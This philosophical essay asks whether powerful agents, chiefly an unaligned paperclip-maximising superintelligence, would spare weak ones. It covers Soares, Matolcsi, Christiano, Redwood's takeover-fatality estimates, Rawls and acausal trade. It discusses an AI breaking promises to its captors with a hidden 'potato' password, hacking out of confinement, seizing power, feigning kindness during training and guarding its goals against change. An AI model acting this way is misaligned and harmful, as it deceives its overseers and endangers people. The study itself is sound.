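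Soares then imagines a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock does the same thing whatever the agent does, so the agent defects. A party that will never retaliate or withhold anything is in the same position as the rock. The planet's inhabitants, who have almost no weapons, are close to that position.

He allows an exception when other players cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. Suppose 10 per cent of the players an agent might meet are rocks, and the rest follow this rule. As in the dilemma between the humans and the maximiser, mutual cooperation is worth 2 paperclips, mutual defection 1, and exploiting a cooperator 3. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 2 paperclips a game. An agent that exploits rocks gets 3 from each rock but only 1 from everyone else, or 1.2 on average. With these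 payoffs, exploiting rocks is worthwhile only if they make up more than half of the players.

If some games have higher stakes than others, the agent should count the paperclips at stake, not the players. Soares considers a bargain in which humans want half of the universe the maximiser could reach. Agents elsewhere who objected to its exploiting humans would have to offer it more than half a universe of paperclips, and he doubts that they could. He also doubts that many would object, since he sees no great virtue in cooperating with a rock. His first doubt is much weaker if humans want only to keep their planet, which is the request his critics concentrate on.

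Sharing a decision theory doesn't by itself create the link between agents' choices that cooperation needs. DiGiovanni (2023) adds, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that a strong agent that expects others to give in may even prefer to make its choices independent of theirs. Causal reasoners can still cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's programs. Each can run a program that cooperates if the other's is identical and otherwise defects. A party that can't read the other's program can't take part in this arrangement.

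### Promises that the weak cannot check

Weak parties do sometimes control something that the strong want. Imagine that humans have locked the maximiser inside a computer, and that it offers them half the universe in return for its freedom. (Soares expects that it would really just manipulate them or hack its way out, but he sets this aside.)

Suppose the humans would release it with probability $a$ if it meant to keep its promise, and with probability $b$ if it meant to break it. If it promises to give up a fraction $f$ of the universe, honesty gets it $a(1-f)$ on average and dishonesty gets it $b$. It therefore has reason to be honest only if

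$$f<\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A maximiser that promises the humans half the universe gains by keeping its promise only if they are more than twice as likely to release an honest maximiser as a dishonest one. If they can't tell the two apart, $a$ equals $b$ and it has no reason to give them anything. They would release a dishonest maximiser too if they reasoned that an even chance of half the universe is worth a quarter of it, and that this is the best offer they will get.

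A dishonest maximiser would want to seem understandable even more than an honest one would want people to understand its mind. The dishonest one could hide a detail in its mind that only very capable agents would notice, such as the password "potato", and keep its promises only to agents that found it. That would let it cheat humans while still trading with advanced aliens. Soares thinks that anyone who could see through such tricks would know enough to build a superintelligence that helped people without any bargain. That may be too strong, since checking something is often easier than making it.

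The formula suggests that the humans should ask for less. Soares puts a single star system at about 1 part in $10^{24}$ of the reachable universe, so honesty would need to raise the maximiser's chance of release by only that fraction. He thinks the bargain would still fail. A superintelligence could review how the humans decided, see that they had never examined the relevant part of its mind, and become almost certain that its honesty had made no difference. He compares the evidence needed for that level of certainty to about 75 coin tosses.

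This is the least convincing of Soares's replies. A superintelligence might learn a great deal about what its makers looked at, but it would need to be nearly certain that it had the right theory of how choices depend on one another. Nobody has such a theory yet, as the disputes about logical causality show. Soares grants that his numbers could be wrong, though he would expect humans to get an asteroid rather than a star.

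### Payment from far away

Distant agents who care about humans might pay the maximiser to spare them, but they would have to pay in paperclips, and Soares thinks they could do more good elsewhere. They could support flourishing civilisations in places that friendly agents already control, without having to outbid a maximiser for every star. He accepts that the maximiser might store scans of human brains in case it met aliens who wanted to buy them. But then people would survive because the aliens were compassionate.

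The maximiser might also suspect that it is in a simulation whose creators reward kindness. Soares asks why the creators wouldn't reward it for being good at achieving its own goals, or for making some other object they happened to like. He thinks people imagine kind simulators because they want things to turn out well.

Humans also could not compensate the maximiser out of what it gave them. Suppose it gave them half the universe, and they used this half to run simulated copies of it and reward the kind copies with 1 per cent of the universe in paperclips. The maximiser would then get 51 per cent of the universe by being kind, when it could have kept the whole universe.

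In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi accepts this last argument and proposes that someone else reward the AI for sparing people. In some worlds, humans may build a friendly superintelligence and come to control a large part of the universe. They could then run many simulations of societies about to build their first superintelligence, realistic enough that a young AI could not tell whether its world was one of them. If an AI took over a simulated world and bound itself never to harm the people there, the simulators would give it ten real planets. Otherwise it could expect at most a computer to run on. Like the players on the donation ladder, the AI would have to choose before it knew its position.

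By accepting, a maximiser loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. It should accept if the probability $s$ that it is in such a simulation satisfies

$$10s>1-s,$$

which is true when $s$ is above about 9 per cent. Matolcsi also has an answer to Soares's question about the simulators' motives. The descendants of a civilisation have an unusually good reason to simulate the moment when it nearly lost everything, so a young AI should take seriously the possibility that they are the ones watching.

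The maximiser may lose more from delay than from giving up the planet. If it has to work around the people living there, it will start expanding later, and some galaxies will move out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by Toby Ord that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Ten planets wouldn't make up for that, so the simulators would have to offer more, but still only a tiny part of what they owned.

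The scheme would also create new powerless beings. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be actors or figures with no experiences, and would otherwise give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. He can't replace the AI with an unconscious stand-in, because if the simulators never created conscious AIs, a conscious AI in the real world would know that its world was real.

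### Who would pay, and why

One commenter objected that "two can play this game". Maximisers that won could also run simulations, in which kindness brought no reward, and they would have far more resources for doing so. Matolcsi largely agrees that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to a maximiser that reasons well, though he thinks it might influence one that doesn't. That leaves a trade between the worlds humans control and the worlds maximisers control.

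Suppose humans win in a fraction $p$ of otherwise similar worlds, and sparing them in the others would take a fraction $c$ of a world's resources. If a maximiser values resources in proportion to their amount, the humans who win must offer a share $x$ of what they own, where

$$x>\frac{(1-p)\,c}{p}.$$

If humans win in a tenth of worlds, and sparing them in the others takes a billionth of the resources there, they need to offer only 9 billionths of the resources in the worlds they win. If they win in only one world in 10 billion, even offering everything they own there isn't enough.

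Soares thinks $p$ could be far lower than people's confidence in success suggests. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and every outcome happens in some branch. Someone can think humanity has a 20 per cent chance without thinking that it wins in 20 per cent of branches, because the result may already be the same in nearly all of them. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that something can travel faster than light wouldn't expect one photon in a billion to do it. Soares calculates that if it would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses to save humanity, the survivors couldn't buy even one star for those who lost.

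Matolcsi replies that the branches needn't have separated recently. A human civilisation that diverged from ours two hundred years ago could also give up resources for a rescue. Soares answers that such distantly related civilisations would have many more doomed ones to rescue, and less reason to feel attached to any one of them. They would also be bidding against maximisers in other branches that wanted the same resources for their own ends.

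Soares withdrew part of his case after a private discussion with Matolcsi. He had argued that simulators would waste most of their effort on doomed civilisations that had never existed, but he now agreed that this wouldn't prevent the trade. He also conceded that a significant share of the aliens who rescued people might be honouring a kind of contract. He still thought the simulations were unnecessary, since aliens who met a maximiser could simply buy its captives. He also expected the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

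These concessions make it harder to say that the weak have no leverage at all, but their leverage depends on what their benefactors care about. Soares noticed that when people say they would rescue a doomed alien species, they don't usually add that the aliens must be the sort who would have rescued them. This suggests that cosmopolitan concern moves them, not the terms of a trade. Matolcsi admits that someone who wanted only to maximize happiness across all worlds should reject his scheme, because it gives up ten planets to save one. He supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

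He would like people to commit now, while they are still afraid. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubts they can. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, but the adult will ignore the vow unless he still wants comic books. Similarly, people who had survived and felt safe would keep their commitment only if they still thought it worthwhile.

Matolcsi's scheme therefore protects the weak through a sponsor, as when Felix paid for his animals, but here the sponsor is a luckier version of the people in danger. Only beings that might have become powerful have such sponsors. In some other world, luckier versions of the planet's inhabitants may well control a galaxy, but there is probably no world in which chickens control one and want to save other chickens.

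### Whether slight kindness is enough

The strong might also spare the weak because they care about them a little. Soares doesn't think anyone can count on this. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he compares the wish for every mind to flourish with a taste for vanilla ice cream. The wish is much more generous, but it is still something humans happen to want. People may hope that an ant queen gets what she desires, but their hope will not make her hope the same for them.

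Christiano agreed with this claim but objected that a tiny amount of kindness towards the weak agents that actually exist might be enough. He has pointed out elsewhere that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on minor goals, such as respecting gods they don't believe in.

Christiano argues from humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. He thinks they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weak agents, and that it would be surprising if other minds were all a million times less kind. A mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include some kindness, and selection would hardly remove such a small amount because it barely affects the mind's success. Yudkowsky gives a long list of the accidents that made humans kind, but Christiano thinks the length of the list makes it more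 likely that other species have their own causes of kindness, whereas if there had been only one cause, humans might easily have been a rare exception.

Soares replied that kindness has to take the right form. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, an agent with a slight preference for helping humans might do nothing to give them what they wanted, because it preferred a similar use of the same resources. It might also grant people wishes that ruined them. Christiano thought that an agent trying to help would notice if people hated the result and try something else, and that it could always leave them alone, which wouldn't require it to understand their interests very well. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that such an agent would keep humans alive and alter them to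 suit itself.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) gives rough probabilities for what would happen to people if AI systems seized power. If the systems had no motive to keep people alive, their industry would probably kill everyone as a side effect. But working around humans would probably delay them by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The notes put the chance that they would have at least a slight motive at about 85 per cent, counting both kindness and the prospect of others giving them something in return. They put the chance that a slight motive would fail to protect people at about 20 per cent. A slight motive also wouldn't stop AI systems from killing people to win power. Overall, the notes estimate that about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction.

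One reader accepted the outline of this argument but gave very different probabilities. He gave only about a 1 per cent chance that the AI systems would spare humans out of kindness, another 1 per cent that humans in other branches would offer them something in return for sparing humans, and 5 to 10 per cent that aliens would. All of these figures are guesses, and they differ widely because people disagree about what kinds of minds exist or will exist.

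Even if Christiano is right about how common slight kindness is, it protects only those whom the strong can spare by giving up almost nothing. Humans are probably at least slightly kind in his sense, but they still kill huge numbers of chickens because they like eating chicken much more than they care about chickens. An agent might also have equally slight but nastier preferences, such as enjoying power over others. Christiano accepts this possibility and argues only against the view that AI systems would be completely indifferent.

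He and Soares disagree about how often kindness arises and how much good a little of it would do, but both treat kindness as a value that an agent may have or lack. Bostrom's sand-counter could follow their whole debate without error and not become any kinder.

### Restraint and concern

Two species can leave each other alone without either caring about the other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes wolves that live among baboons and have learned not to eat their young, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. In both cases the stronger species shows restraint because it benefits. If farmers had cheap mechanical pollinators, this reason for protecting bees would disappear.

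In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a different kind of concern for others, which he calls niceness. ("Clippy" is the paperclip maximiser.) A nice agent responds directly to the preferences of others. If someone doesn't want to die, the nice agent treats that as a reason in itself not to kill him, though other reasons may outweigh it. Carlsmith's example comes from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belonged to very slow aliens. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter the aliens to escape, even if he had the power to.

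By this standard, an agent can want the universe to contain good things and still not be nice. Carlsmith says an all-powerful utilitarian might in theory have as much reason as the maximiser to take people apart, since it could use their atoms to make something much happier. It would value welfare but give no special weight to the wishes of those already alive. A nice agent would let its neighbours use their own land for things it found pointless, such as making paperclips, as long as they weren't hurting anyone.

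Niceness can cover weak reasoners, and animals so far as they have preferences. Carlsmith is inclined to extend it to sophisticated agents that might not be conscious, including a maximiser that felt nothing. He doesn't think people should simply add up everyone's preferences and satisfy as many as possible. That approach has trouble with sadists, and with people who don't exist yet and so have no preferences to respond to.

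Restraint and concern can lead to the same behaviour for a long time, but to different behaviour when power shifts. Suppose every planet, including this one, is worth one unit to the visitors, and conquest becomes easier as they expand. Some visitors care only about their own ends, while others would also give up a millionth of what they own to spare the inhabitants.

| Planets the visitors own | Losses from conquest, in planets | Most that the slightly kind would give up, in planets | Visitors without concern | Slightly kind visitors |
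|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.00001 | Spare | Spare |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Conquer | Conquer |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 10 | Conquer | Spare |

At first both kinds of visitor hold back, because they would lose more by fighting than the planet is worth. Later the inhabitants can no longer defend themselves, and from then on visitors without concern for them take the planet. The slightly kind visitors eventually become so rich that they spare it, because they hardly notice the loss of one planet. The inhabitants are in most danger in between, when they have lost their leverage and the visitors' kindness can't yet make up for it. The inhabitants would be safe throughout if the visitors were kind enough to give up more than half a planet when they owned 10,000.

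Power can also shift towards the weak. If the inhabitants were catching up, visitors who felt no concern for them might decide to attack while it was still easy. Concern would give the visitors a reason not to attack, though fear could outweigh it. If the inhabitants did catch up, even visitors who had never cared about them would begin to treat them with respect.

Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of tolerance often come from letting parties with different values and roughly comparable power avoid fighting. These benefits largely disappear in the scenarios that worry Yudkowsky, where either AI systems or humans end up with all the power. Carlsmith thinks it is too early to dismiss the benefits, because there may be important earlier stages when neither side can dominate. AI systems might then have reason to join humans in building a fair distribution of power.

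A period in which kindness is useful might also produce agents that value it. Christiano mentions that AI developers train their systems in conditions where being kind to humans, or at least appearing so, is a very good strategy. Some systems might come to care about people as a result, while others might learn only that kindness is useful for now. As long as it remained useful, their behaviour alone might not show which had happened.

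## Whether agreement before knowing who one is would cover everyone

The planet's inhabitants would be much safer if they and the visitors had agreed how the strong should treat the weak before either side knew which it would be. If both sides had also thought they might turn out to be cows, they would have had reason to protect cows too. Philosophers use imaginary agreements like this to work out what fairness requires. Some writers on acausal trade go further and suggest that rational agents have reason to keep such agreements. But the visitors know who they are and what they want, so it isn't obvious why they should reason as if they didn't.

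### The original position

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi distinguished two ways of choosing between capitalism and socialism. A wealthy capitalist may prefer capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official at best. Harsanyi called this a personal preference. The capitalist would express a moral preference if he chose as though he had an equal chance of taking anyone's place in society. Among $n$ people that chance is $1/n$, so the expected value of a social system is

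$$\frac{1}{n}(u_1+u_2+\dots+u_n),$$

where $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the utilities that the $n$ people would have under it. This is simply their average utility, which Harsanyi thought moral judgments should try to maximise.

The chooser has to imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. Someone judging a fish-heavy menu for a student dormitory should consider the students' taste for fish rather than her own. Harsanyi thought such comparisons between people were possible because the same basic psychological laws govern all human preferences, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would presumably want what that person wants.

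In Rawls's version, the original position, people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, race, sex, talents and even their views about what makes a life good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, this stops the rich and powerful from using their advantages to get better terms. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone wants, and the only thing she doesn't know is which person she is. Rawls hid people's desires as well, because unjust institutions may have shaped them. In a segregated society, a rule that gave equal weight to every desire would count the desires of racists.

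Rawls also thought that people in this position would guard against the worst outcome, so they would allow only inequalities that benefit those who have least. Harsanyi objected that someone who always reasoned like this would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

### Extending the veil to other species

Neither version clearly covers cows. Harsanyi's way of comparing utilities relies on human psychology, and Rawls was concerned with moral persons, beings that can have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. The planet's inhabitants would probably qualify, however weak they were. Rawls said these capacities were enough to be owed equal justice and left open whether they were necessary, though he presumed equal justice did not extend to animals.

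In *Animal Rights*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that Rawls's own reasoning should have led him to include animals. The veil hides race, sex and talent because nobody deserves to gain or lose by things they did nothing to earn. But nobody earns their species or their ability to reason either, so the veil should hide these too. Rowlands imagines a soul between lives. God won't tell it which body comes next, but lets it choose the moral rules of the world it will live in. Rowlands thinks it should choose a world of vegetarians, because a human would lose some pleasant meals by not eating meat, while a farm animal would lose far more by being eaten.

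Rowlands argues that the soul need not plan for becoming a rock, even though nobody earns the ability to feel, because nothing would matter to it if it were a rock. He also accepts that no actual person could have been a cow. The story is only a way of disciplining one's reasoning, and imagining having been a different human with different parents makes no more literal sense than imagining having been a cow.

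To see how much difference the veil can make, suppose there are four inhabitants and five farm animals for every visitor, and that the same individuals exist whatever the visitors do. The table shows how good each individual's life is, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Visitor | Inhabitant | Animal | Average without animals | Average with animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the planet | 100 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
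| Spare the inhabitants and let them farm | 90 | 80 | 10 | 82 | 46 |
| Spare the inhabitants and end farming | 90 | 70 | 60 | 74 | 67 |

Visitors who know they are visitors take the planet. A visitor who thought she might be anyone except an animal would spare the inhabitants and let them keep farming animals. If she thought she might be an animal too, she would end that farming. Rawls's more cautious rule gives the same answers in this example, so the outcome here depends on who she thinks she might be.

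### Why anyone should accept the veil

Each visitor would lose 10 points by reasoning this way, and Rawls doesn't claim that it would be irrational to refuse. In the original position, moral limits constrain an otherwise self-interested choice. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone. Rawls answered that it doesn't need to. In his view, it only helps people see what follows from convictions about justice that they already hold, and Bostrom's sand-counter has no such convictions.

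Rowlands openly relies on a moral premise too. He distinguishes a Hobbesian contract, which binds people because they benefit from it, from a Kantian contract, which helps them discover what is right. His own contract is Kantian, and he thinks people should obey its principles because those principles are morally correct.

Harsanyi's equal chances look more neutral, since people commonly assign equal probabilities to possibilities they know nothing about. But Harsanyi acknowledged in a footnote that the equal chances could also express the moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same initial weight. The visitors know who they are, so only the moral principle could give them a reason to use equal chances.

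Powerful parties sometimes really don't know how things will turn out. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals that rivals might make before advanced AI transforms the world. While nobody knows who will come out ahead, each can insure itself by agreeing to share, but once one power has pulled ahead, it is too late to negotiate. Self-interested parties therefore have a reason to protect whichever of them ends up weak, but only those at risk of falling behind can insure themselves this way.

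### Deals made before existence

In *Acausal trade*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a much deeper kind of ignorance. Each possible goal has a "waiting soul", and the souls negotiate before the universe begins, when none of them knows which agents will exist. This could protect many more beings than an ordinary bargain, because a soul could represent a cow's wish to avoid pain even though the cow can't negotiate.

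The souls need to decide how much weight each goal should get. If every goal had equal weight, one with a billionth of a chance of belonging to anyone would count as much as one that was almost certain to. Armstrong therefore prefers to weight each goal by the probability that an agent with that goal will exist. For a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, the souls would agree to maximise

$$p_Pu_P+p_Su_S,$$

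where $p_P$ and $p_S$ are the two agents' chances of existing, and $u_P$ and $u_S$ are the numbers of paperclips and staples.

Suppose that only one of two agents will exist, a paperclip maximiser or a staple maximiser, and that the paperclip maximiser has an 80 per cent chance. It turns out to be the one that exists, and it can make either one paperclip or six staples. Under the agreement, the paperclip is worth 0.8 and the staples are worth $6\times0.2$, or 1.2, so it should make the staples. It would make them for an agent that never existed and could never have done anything for it in return.

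Armstrong thinks an existing agent has no reason to accept this. Suppose a perfect predictor tells someone that she had an even chance of being born with completely different values, which she finds stupid. She gains nothing by acting on those values, because she already exists with her own.

A defender of updatelessness could reply that paying in counterfactual mugging also gains the agent nothing once the coin has landed. But an agent that expects to meet such predictors can gain by committing before the toss to pay, whereas no agent can commit to anything before it exists. Armstrong adds that an agent that rejected the deal would never profit by changing its mind. This seems right if updatelessness is rational because it is profitable. Someone who defends updatelessness for other reasons would need to explain why those reasons also apply to goals the agent has never had.

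*Acausal trade* allows some exceptions. An agent might be unsure whether it is a simulation that someone is running to negotiate for a future agent. A large network of agents might punish anyone who broke the agreement. Or the world in which the agent never existed might be real, and the agent might care what happens there. In each case the agent could gain something by complying, but a cow could not offer that gain or enforce the agreement.

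Armstrong also considers a narrower agreement that counts a goal only if an agent with that goal exists at some time. The paperclip maximiser in the example above could then ignore staples, but cows would still count because they exist. However, if agents join only when they expect to do better than without trading, they have no reason to include cows for the cows' own sake.

### Whose probabilities, and which possible agents?

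Even agents that wanted to keep such a deal would have to agree on the probabilities. In the example, the paperclip maximiser should make staples if the staple maximiser's chance of existing was above one in seven, and paperclips if it was lower. Two agents could reason perfectly and still disagree about whether that chance was 10 or 20 per cent. Each would also benefit if the others accepted probabilities that made its own goal common. Disagreements about probability are usually settled by looking at evidence, but any agent's evidence includes the fact that it exists, which the deal requires it to ignore.

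The souls also need a list of possible agents. Armstrong wonders how hard they would have to work to avoid dealing with agents whose existence is logically impossible. A list of every conceivable goal would have another problem. It would include both the wish that cows suffer and the wish that they don't, and these would cancel out if they had equal weight.

Harsanyi's average faces a similar problem with minds that exist only if others create them, because the veil doesn't settle whether to count those that are never created. Suppose the animals in the table would never be born if farming ended, and that 0 represents a life no better than never existing. If the chooser counts only those who would exist, ending farming gives an average of 74 and allowing it gives 46, so she should end it. If she also counts each animal that would never be born as 0, the average without farming falls to 37,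 so she should allow it, even though the animals' lives would be barely worth living.

### From a pact to a moral law

*The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that acausal deals lead to a universal moral law. He published it on April Fools' Day, so it may not be entirely serious, but the argument shows how a strategic agreement might come to resemble morality.

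Alexander begins with two superintelligences that meet in space. One wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks, and both can tell that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They can avoid the war by merging into one agent that weights paperclips at 60 per cent and thumbtacks at 40. Alexander calls this a values handshake. He then supposes that every logically coherent universe exists, and that superintelligences in different universes can work out what the others are like. They could all agree to replace their goals with an average of everyone's.

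Weaker members might get less weight in this average. But Alexander thinks counterfactual mugging gives a reason to treat them better. A poor woman might tell a rich man that she would have given him money if their positions had been reversed, provided she predicted that he would do the same for her. Someone who would pay in counterfactual mugging might also give her money. Powerful superintelligences might likewise give weak ones extra weight, because they could have been weak themselves.

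It isn't clear that the powerful would agree to equal weights even if they ignored their own strength. Suppose the paperclip maximiser had an equal chance of being the stronger or the weaker party. Weighting by strength would give its goal 60 per cent of the weight if it were stronger and 40 per cent if it were weaker, an average of 50 per cent. Equal weights would also give it 50 per cent, so it would be indifferent if it valued every percentage point equally. It would have reason to favour equal weights if extra weight mattered more to it when it had little, or if the weak gained more from equal weights than the strong lost.

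Alexander concludes that, with this extra weight for the weak, the pact would aim to maximise total utility among everyone willing to join. He then equates this with maximising the total utility of every entity in the universe, which utilitarians regard as the moral law. But that is a much larger group than those willing to join, because it includes cows, infants and anyone who understands the pact and refuses to join.

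Alexander gives three reasons why the merged superintelligence would care about mortals who aren't full members:

- Some of its members would have inherited altruistic values from the species that created them.
- A mortal species might one day create a superintelligence that joins the pact on condition that the pact has treated its creators well.
- Mortals might become provisional members by doing what the superintelligence wants, in return for help such as a pleasant simulated afterlife.

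The second and third reasons could protect the planet's inhabitants, but not cows, which won't build a superintelligence or knowingly serve one. The first reason could protect cows, but only because someone already cared about them. The sand-counter might not join, since it would gain nothing from what other members did in their own universes.

### Forgetting one's position and forgetting one's goals

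Alexander says that counterfactual mugging "gets us most of the way" to Rawls's veil. The remaining distance is large. An agent that pays the mugger ignores how the coin landed, but it still wants money. An updateless agent chooses a policy by comparing values of

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of being in position $s$, and $u(s)$ is how well the policy would serve the agent's goal in that position. Only the position changes from one term to the next. In Harsanyi's average, the utility function changes too, because the chooser imagines having each person's preferences as well as their circumstances.

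Suppose a paperclip maximiser is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the strong take everything, it makes 100 paperclips when strong and none when weak, an average of 50. If the strong spare weaker reasoners, it makes 95 when strong and 15 when weak, an average of 55. The average is higher because no war destroys the weaker side's factories, so the maximiser prefers this second rule. If the rule also sets aside pasture for cows, and this reduces output by one paperclip in either position, the average falls to 54. The maximiser therefore prefers the rule without the pasture.

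Adding another position, in which the maximiser has a cow's body, wouldn't help, because it would judge that position by how many paperclips it could make there. It would mind any pain it felt only as far as the pain interfered with making paperclips. Rowlands's soul plans for being a cow because it would care about suffering if it were one, but it dismisses the possibility of being a rock because nothing would matter to it then. The maximiser can dismiss a cow's suffering in a similar way, because the suffering itself wouldn't matter to it.

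Someone who believed in reincarnation and cared about her own future pain would have a selfish reason to follow the soul's rules, one that doesn't depend on a moral principle. The maximiser doesn't dislike pain, so even a proof of reincarnation wouldn't give it that reason.

Oesterheld also uses updatelessness without asking agents to forget their goals. Superrational cooperators might be tempted to change the weights if they learned that their common standard favours other goals. He thinks they should commit to the weights before receiving such information, and that the information could even be harmful. Each cooperator still makes this commitment to advance a goal it already has.

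### Uncertainty about one's own values

An agent that was unsure of its own goals would not have to pretend in order to consider different utility functions. Many people don't know how much animals would matter to them if they thought about it carefully. Suppose someone gives probability $c$ to the possibility that she would care about cows. Protecting them means giving up something worth 1 unit to her now, and would be worth 50 units to her if it turned out that she did care. She has reason to protect them if $50c$ is more than 1, that is, if $c$ is above 2 per cent. She can reason this way without a moral premise, as long as she wants to act on whatever values she would have after reflection and can compare what is at stake under different values.

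But being unsure of one's goals isn't enough to protect cows. A machine might be unsure whether it wants paperclips or staples, yet be certain that it doesn't care about cows. Another might suspect that it would enjoy making them suffer. The cows' protection depends on what the agent thinks it might value, and rational choice theory doesn't require that to include their welfare.

Agents also have less reason to bind themselves when they are uncertain about their values than when they are uncertain about their position. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it cares only about paperclips or only about cows. Using all its land for the right goal would be worth 100, using it all for the wrong one would be worth nothing, and dividing it would be worth 60 either way. If the agent had to decide now, it should divide the land, because choosing one goal would be worth only 50 on average.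 If it could first find out what it valued, it should wait, since it could then get 100. It has no reason to promise the cows a share beforehand, and if it learned that it cared only about paperclips, it would use all the land for them.

An agent might also expect its values to change, and worry about how its future self will judge what it does now. But Bostrom argues that most agents would try to prevent changes to their final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. The maximiser would therefore try to avoid coming to care about cows, and wouldn't set aside pasture in case it did.

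People may remain uncertain about animals for a very long time, and this uncertainty gives them a reason to avoid harm they couldn't undo. The sand-counter has no such uncertainty, and it can remain sure of what it wants without making a mistake about probability or its own interests.

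## Whether the derivations are neutral between value systems

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), cooperators all maximise one weighted sum of their goals, so somebody has to decide which goals to include, how to measure them and how much each should count. Gauthier's bargainers have to settle similar questions. Any of these decisions could introduce a moral premise or a bias towards familiar goals, even though ECL seems to avoid the moral premise behind the veil of ignorance by not requiring anyone to forget who they are or what they want.

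### Which goals can take part

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent's values must meet before ECL can help it. The agent must care about what the world is like, not only about its own actions or state of mind. It must care about places where other cooperators may live. Those cooperators must be able to work out what the agent wants and have some power to bring it about. Finally, everyone must do better by cooperating than by pursuing only their own goals.

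Oesterheld thinks most people can meet the requirement to care about the world, even if their ethics isn't consequentialist. He cites a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers described their values as consequentialist, while 44.1 per cent chose deontology or virtue ethics, which judge people partly by the rules they follow or the character they show. Someone who refuses to kill, he argues, usually also wants fewer murders elsewhere, and strangers can help with that. But this counts only part of her ethics. If she thinks it wrong to lie even to prevent two lies by other people, a distant cooperator who considered only her wish for less lying would still tell the lie.

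Some excellent reasoners fail the other conditions. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a distant civilisation with art, science and advanced decision theory, who care only about members of their own species. Namuhs could not exist under our laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs, so nobody here can do anything for them. He also imagines a civilisation that wants only new and interesting mathematics, and is so much better at it than anyone else that outside help is almost worthless to it.

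Agents can meet every other condition and still have nothing to gain from trade. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen wants paperclips, a king in another universe wants staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. If a ton of steel makes the same amount of either product in either universe, each ton the queen turns into staples gives the king as many staples as she loses in paperclips. If large factories are more efficient than small ones, the two rulers do best by ignoring each other.

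How easily strangers can guess what an agent wants also matters. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. A machine that had all of them except the dislike of repetition might fill the future with one perfect experience, played over and over. If alien values are equally fragile, a stranger who got one detail wrong might achieve almost nothing. Oesterheld is more hopeful, because a cooperator doesn't have to help any particular species. If many value systems are similar, a failed attempt to serve one will probably still benefit another, but a failed attempt to serve a value system unlike any other would not have this benefit.

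Lukas Gloor considers a related problem in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how to reduce suffering. MSR is an older name for ECL. Gloor imagines two value systems, Straightforwardism, whose priorities most other cooperators share, and Complicatedism, whose priorities hardly anyone shares. If everyone chooses the projects that most obviously help many value systems, the Complicatedists may give up their own projects and get nothing back. Gloor suggests that cooperators should sometimes pick a rare value system at random and study how to help it. But he also advises people to consider only value systems they can observe on Earth, because those are the ones they know how to help. Aliens would presumably do the same with the values they know. This saves everyone effort, but it doesn't help value systems with no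 followers nearby.

Cooperators must also decide which version of an agent's values to serve. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned, Oesterheld thinks we should go by what she would want if she knew. He admits he is tempted to apply the same reasoning to people who want to preserve wild nature, because he suspects that many of them would change their minds if they understood how much wild animals suffer. But they could reply that he would want to leave nature alone if he had spent more time contemplating its beauty. He proposes correcting each agent's values only in ways that agent would approve of. This is fair in principle, but it requires cooperators to know even more about strangers.

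These conditions favour goals that are wide in scope, that others can guess, and that others can easily serve, whether or not those goals are good. So ECL has not yet relied on a moral premise, but it already offers much more to a utilitarian than to a Namuh.

### Measuring satisfaction

A utility function shows which gambles an agent prefers, and multiplying all its numbers by 100 changes none of those preferences. Suppose one agent assigns 4 to strawberry cake and 1 to vanilla, and another assigns 1 to each. Their total utility is highest when the first agent gets the strawberry cake, and it doesn't matter who gets the vanilla. If we write the first agent's values as 400 and 100, which describes the same preferences, the total is highest when she gets all the cake.

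Finnveden points out that his condition for whether two sides can both gain from a deal is the same in any units, so it doesn't require a common scale. For example, counting staples in boxes of a thousand would make a paperclip maximiser's help look a thousand times smaller and a staple maximiser's help look a thousand times larger, and the two changes would cancel out. Choosing among the possible deals requires something more.

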